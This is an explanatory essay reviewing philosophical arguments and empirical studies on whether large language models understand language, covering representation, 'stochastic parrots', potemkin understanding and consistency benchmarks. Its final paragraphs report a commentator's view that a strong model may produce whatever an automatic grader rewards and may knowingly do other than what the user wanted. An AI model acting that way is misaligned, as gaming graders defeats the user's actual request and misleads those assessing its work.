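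In Fodor's study, people's ratings of the sentences were surprisingly almost uncorrelated with brain activity. This may be partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. A poor match with brain scans therefore doesn't show that a system failed to grasp the sentences, because by that test the raters failed too. A good match is also weak evidence of understanding, since some earlier studies found that even untrained networks predicted brain activity fairly well. And a state can carry information, guide behaviour and be wrong without resembling anything in a human brain.

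### Whether models represent only acceptable text

Ruyant takes a more radical view in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts and doesn't represent the world at all. The model's makers define this class when they choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. On this view, if a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for the English word, not for a kind of astronomical object. Ruyant therefore treats a conversation with a chatbot as a fiction in which users imagine how such a conversation would go, though they can turn the result into a real text, for example by sending it as an email.

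Ruyant treats models as tools, and thinks that what a tool represents depends on the norms for using it. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a tourist mistakenly uses it in Brussels. Ruyant thinks people make a similar mistake when they take a chatbot's output as a description of the world, and gives three reasons: many tokens are only pieces of words and don't stand for anything, the training data are texts rather than measurements of the world, and the makers call the product a language model.

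None of these reasons is very strong. The letters of "Lisbon" don't stand for parts of Lisbon, but the word still stands for the city. Othello-GPT was trained only on transcripts, yet its internal states track the board. As for the name, developers also promote their models as sources of information and test them for factual accuracy. They treat made-up facts as a defect and use post-training to reduce them, which counts against Ruyant's claim that we shouldn't call these a defect because models aren't designed to be accurate about the world. If norms decide what a model represents, these norms favour the world at least as much as they favour text.

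Ruyant is also partly answering a different question from Coelho Mollo and Millière. Ruyant asks what the whole model represents for the people who use it, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its internal states represent for the model. A weather forecaster's computer could model the atmosphere for its users without any of its internal states representing the atmosphere for the computer. Ruyant allows that parts of a language model may mirror the grammar of the sentences it processes. Probes and interventions can't refute Ruyant's claim, because it is about the norms for using a product.

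Experiments can test a stronger claim, that nothing inside a model tracks anything except acceptable text. If that were so, two situations should produce the same internal state whenever they allow the same continuations. Vafa's Othello results partly support this, since the model often confused boards that allowed the same next moves. But Li's probes could tell such boards apart, because a difference that doesn't affect the next move can affect a later one. Over a long enough text, nearly every difference between situations affects what one can acceptably write about them. Tracking acceptable text and tracking the world are therefore much less separate than Ruyant's contrast suggests.

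Popular misconceptions can help test whether a model tracks the world or only what text is acceptable. A model that tracked only acceptable text would have no internal state that distinguished a popular misconception from a popular truth. A model that also tracked the world might have such a state even while repeating the misconception, and changing that state should change its answers to related factual questions. Othello transcripts can't provide this test because they contain only legal moves.

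## Surface patterns or understanding: what the tests show

Ruyant's claim is about what models represent. A similar but better-known claim is that models only join words by probability, without understanding text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random) to make this point in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In their view, a model's text seems coherent only because readers make it so. Readers form an idea of the writer's beliefs and intentions even when there is no writer.

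Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, defends a more precise version, the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully, so words with related meanings tend to occur in similar places. A system that responds only to where words occur will therefore produce text that looks meaningful. Titus argues that a system has understanding only if the best causal explanation of its behaviour refers to what its internal states mean (the "Functioning Criterion"). A model might write "Austin" because an internal state stood for Texas, or only because "Austin" often follows words like those in the prompt. Where word statistics are enough to explain the behaviour, Titus prefers that explanation because it is simpler.

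One of Titus's examples is Word2Vec, a program from 2013 that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. To find the word that is to Cambodia as "Swiss" is to Switzerland, one solves

Switzerland − Swiss = Cambodia − x

and looks for the word whose list is closest to x, which should be "Cambodian". One version of Word2Vec solved 55% of analogies about meaning, such as "brother is to sister as grandson is to …", although its training rewarded only the prediction of nearby words. Titus accepts that the lists carry information about meaning, but thinks one can explain these results without supposing that they have the function of carrying it.

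Word2Vec makes a famous human mistake. Psychologists describe Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. People tend to choose the second, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia (2017) found that Word2Vec's numbers for the description were also closer to those for "feminist bank teller" than to those for "bank teller", and suggested that something similar happens in people. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's simply tend to occur near the word "feminist". This explanation is convincing for Word2Vec, and it shows that a system can match people's answers, including their mistakes, without any idea of what a feminist is.

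### What the surface claim predicts

In its broadest form, the claim that language models only use surface patterns predicts nothing. Trott points out in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* that a model trained only on text can do only what the statistics of text make possible, so saying that statistics explain its success is almost a tautology. People who rule out in advance that such a model could understand anything have to treat every test it passes as a bad test of understanding, including tests we now use for people. Trott contrasts this view with the "duck test", which holds that whatever behaves as if it understands probably does, and leans towards the duck test if the tests are good enough.

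The surface claim can be tested if it specifies which statistics matter. Suppose models rely on which words occur, their order, and how closely the text resembles something in training. Then rewording a question should often change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same, and a small change in wording should often leave the answer the same even when it changes the meaning. A model that understood what the text was about should do the reverse. Trott gives the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators.

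Some early models failed in the way the surface claim predicts. Trott describes a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in which certain words gave away the answers. BERT had learned to use those words, and once researchers removed the giveaways, it did no better than chance. Psychologists compare such cases to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture.

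Other results count against the claim. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that no statistical model could tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, since the two were equally remote from anything people said. Millière and Buckner report a more recent experiment with models trained only on text where the verb was right next to its subject. The models could have learned to match the verb either to its subject or to the nearest noun, since both rules fitted the text equally well. They still matched the verb to its subject when tested on sentences with many words between the two.

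A more careful sceptic accepts that models can handle new cases, but only ones similar enough to their training examples. This view is harder to refute because "similar enough" is vague. The phrase would have to be read very broadly to cover the AI proofs of 2026, since at least one of them relied on a construction that an expert in the field had never seen.

Titus asked for evidence that changing the internal states that carry meaning can change a model's behaviour, and found the evidence available in 2023 weak. Later experiments, such as one that replaced a model's representation of Texas with that of California, have provided that evidence, but only for the few prompts that researchers have examined closely.

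### Why the training task doesn't settle the matter

Many people argue, without citing any tests, that language models learn only surface patterns because they only predict the next word. Bender, Gebru and colleagues similarly argue that a language model's text can't draw on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

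Millière and Buckner's "redescription fallacy" involves two mistakes. The first is overlooking post-training, which rewards models for things other than predicting text. The second is treating what training rewarded as a full description of what the trained system does. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it doesn't follow that everything we do, including astronomy, is just a way of leaving descendants. Similarly, training rewards a model for predicting the right number after "48,213 + 90,177 =" whether it memorized the answer or worked it out, so "it predicts the next token" doesn't distinguish the two.

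It would be just as wrong to infer that models understand merely because understanding would help them predict. Millière and Buckner note that a model's ability to write plausible chess moves is not mysterious if its training data included thousands of games. Facts about training do settle some questions. For example, mathematicians can prove that certain kinds of network cannot perform certain computations. But most questions about understanding require evidence from the trained model.

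### What understanding adds to a correct answer

Philosophers often illustrate the difference between knowledge and understanding with an example from Duncan Pritchard. A child asks why a house burned down, and the child's father says faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, having heard it from someone reliable, but doesn't understand why, because the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. The child can still give the correct answer to anyone who asks.

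The child lacks a grasp of how the fire depended on the wiring. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes this grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something happened can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. An adult who understands the fire can say that it wouldn't have started this way with the power off, and that an overloaded extension lead is dangerous for much the same reason. These abilities come in degrees, so understanding does too.

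The child does understand the *sentence* "The house burned down because of faulty wiring", at least roughly. Titus asks about this more basic understanding of what words mean, whereas Hills asks about understanding why things are so. But the two overlap for general concepts. Someone who understands the word "haiku" should be able to explain it, recognise haikus they haven't seen before, and say how to turn another kind of poem into one.

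Researchers can test a model for Hills's abilities without deciding whether it is conscious. If models only followed surface patterns, they should be good at giving explanations that appear in many textbooks and much worse at applying them to new cases.

### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues looked for a gap between producing something and understanding it. People can usually understand things they couldn't have produced. Most readers of a good novel, for instance, can answer questions about it but couldn't have written it. West and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 write answers, then asked them to pick the right answer from several options or to answer questions about their own text. The models often matched or beat people at writing, but did worse than people at choosing answers and answering questions.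 These models are now old, but later studies have used the same idea.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why such a gap would matter. We can test people's understanding of a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

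To make this precise, they define an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid, with f* as the correct rule. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus: they think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5 instead of 5-7-5, or they think any three-line poem is a haiku. One question is then enough to test whether a person knows the rule, because only someone who does will reject a 5-8-5 poem about a train. But a model might use a rule that no person would, such as accepting any poem that mentions a season. It would also reject the train poem, which mentions no season, and so pass the test without knowing what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages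 of Russian legend. They conclude that exams made for people are valid tests of a model only if it misunderstands things in the same ways as people do.

This conclusion matters because models now do extremely well on such exams. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, 2026), a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 74 English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's latest university entrance exam. The model answered all of them correctly, by its own estimate in under five minutes. We would normally conclude that a student with this score understood school mathematics, but the score is weaker evidence of a model's understanding if the model could have reached it in ways no student could.

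Mancoridis and colleagues then measured how often models misapply concepts they can define. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
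| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme (a near rhyme)? | About 27%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but used words that didn't rhyme when asked to write in it. When asked about the result, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers.

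They also tested whether models had one consistent but mistaken idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. Each model wrote an example or non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. On average, models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 only 2%, although it misapplied concepts about as often as the other models. Conflicting ideas therefore seem to explain GPT-4o's mistakes well but not DeepSeek-R1's, which look more like those of the person who counts 5-8-5. DeepSeek-R1 may also have consistently disagreed with the graders.

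In another test, which needed no human graders, a model that had answered a standard benchmark question correctly wrote new questions about the same concept, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. About 31% of the grades were wrong. One model, for example, wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it.

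Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also wrongly approve a bad answer. The rate is better described as a lower bound on mistakes, because a model can make a mistake without misunderstanding the concept. Similarly, someone who knows what a third cousin is can still lose count of the generations.

A bigger weakness is that the study doesn't measure how well people do. Mancoridis and colleagues looked at examples of the failures and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. That is easy to believe about rhymes. But some of the items were posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts had decided which psychological biases each post showed. Even someone who understands the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already put into it)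 might disagree with an expert about whether a particular post shows it.

Definitions are also poor keystones, because many students can recite one without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection. They looked only at cases in which a model had defined a concept correctly and also classified several examples correctly, and found that it did only modestly better on further examples. This is a good answer to the objection, at least for classification. The percentages describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken, but the argument about exams applies equally to a perfect score from 2026.

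### Easy questions, asked more than once

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They wrote the questions in groups of four closely related ones. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. A model had to answer every question in a group correctly on every repeated attempt.

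The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When the researchers required consistency, the average for these five fell to about 86%, and the best model scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. The five best models succeeded at least once in every group of questions, so they could evidently do each kind of task, but not reliably.

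Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a person answers 97% of easy questions correctly and makes mistakes at random, the chance of four correct answers in a row is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89.

Occasional slips would therefore lower a model's consistency score, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a concept. It still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the model, which was the main concern of Kelly and colleagues.

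The way they chose the questions also limits what the scores show. They first collected embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media. They then wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. A test made this way is good at finding weaknesses but can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The weaknesses may also be short-lived. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over six months and invites people to submit new questions that current models get wrong.

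Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols. The result was similar on the exam in South Korea, where the free version of the AI tool Perplexity answered 71 of the 74 questions correctly and left two blank because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph. These failures are weak evidence for the surface claim, which is about language, because a person can misread an image and still understand the question about it.

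### Whether people would pass

People also give different answers to the same problem when the wording changes. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1966, people see four cards, showing A, B, 3 and 7, and say which they would turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is A and 7, but most people don't choose the 7. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox tested a problem with the same logic, using the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19 and cards for beer, Coke, 22 and 16. About three-quarters of people correctly chose beer and 16, while hardly anyone solved a version with letters and numbers.

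*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which argues that people and models share some mechanisms of everyday reasoning, found that people often got questions about cause and effect wrong. To check whether these mistakes were just noise, the researchers tested 70 more people and later retested them on the questions they had missed. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain all the mistakes.

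We don't conclude that people who fail Wason's task don't understand "if", or that people who get the Linda question wrong don't understand "and", so a model's sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that it lacks understanding. It does show that one success, by a person or a model, doesn't guarantee success on every version of a problem. This argument is less effective against Mancoridis's results, because GPT-4o wrote lines that it could itself recognise as failing to rhyme, whereas people who get the Linda question wrong think their answer is right.

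To compare people and models fairly, researchers need to know how hard each question is for people. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning with pictures, gives 30 adults the same questions as the models, under the same scoring rules. It counts a question as easy for people if at least 80% of them get it right, and hard if fewer than 70% do. Researchers can then separate the questions that are hard only for models from those that are hard for everyone. A comparison like this would have made Mancoridis's study more convincing.

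### Which failures should count

When people make mistakes, we judge their understanding differently depending on the cause. Mistakes caused by poor eyesight don't count against it, nor do slips that people correct when asked to check. A mistake that someone repeats in the same direction, such as writing haiku with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, does count, though it may show only that they have one part of the concept wrong. The clearest sign that someone doesn't understand a concept is that they can recite its definition but can't apply it to any new example.

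By this standard, the results of *Humanity's First Exam* are weak evidence against understanding in the best models, since most of their mistakes were visual and they usually got the same kinds of question right. The older models in Mancoridis's study did worse, but they still classified nearly three-quarters of the examples correctly. By the ordinary standard, that counts as partial understanding, at least in a student.

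Some tests also unintentionally depend on abilities that people have and models lack. Rhyme depends on sound, but a model trained on text has to infer how words sound from writing. Someone deaf from birth might define a rhyme perfectly and still choose a bad one, and we would blame their lack of hearing rather than their grasp of the concept. A lack of hearing doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's mistakes, because it could identify that its words didn't rhyme but didn't use that information when writing. GPT-4o wrote its answers without first checking a draft, and a person who writes a line without rereading it might make the same mistake.

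Mancoridis's argument about exams also applies to absurd mistakes, although its authors don't draw this conclusion. We take one such mistake as proof that a person lacks a concept because we know how people's abilities go together. For example, anyone who can do calculus can count mugs. If models go wrong in different ways from people, this inference is as unsafe as inferring understanding from a good exam score, and a model that miscounts mugs may still understand calculus.

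It therefore makes sense to require the same abilities of models as of people, but to ask for more evidence that models have them. Titus explains that we need so little evidence about other people because we have seen an enormous amount of their behaviour, we know our own case from the inside, and their brains are like ours. We ask for stronger evidence about octopuses, whose nervous systems are very different. With a model, we have mostly its typed answers, and we share no evolutionary history with it that would suggest it produces them as we would. Varied tests can make up for some of this missing evidence, and experiments on a model's internal states can make up for more, because they show how it reached an answer.

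Trott suggests that understanding has several dimensions and that a system may have some without others. Zvi Mowshowitz describes something similar in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In his experience, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted it to do. This is one commentator's impression, but it concerns the ability to work out a speaker's intent, which is what Bender and Koller mean by understanding.

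The same behaviour could occur if the model understood what the user meant but did something else because training rewarded it. Mowshowitz also thinks that Astra is very good at producing what an automatic grader would reward. To find out whether the model misunderstood, a researcher would have to ask it what the user wanted, separately from giving it the task, and compare its answer with what the user says.
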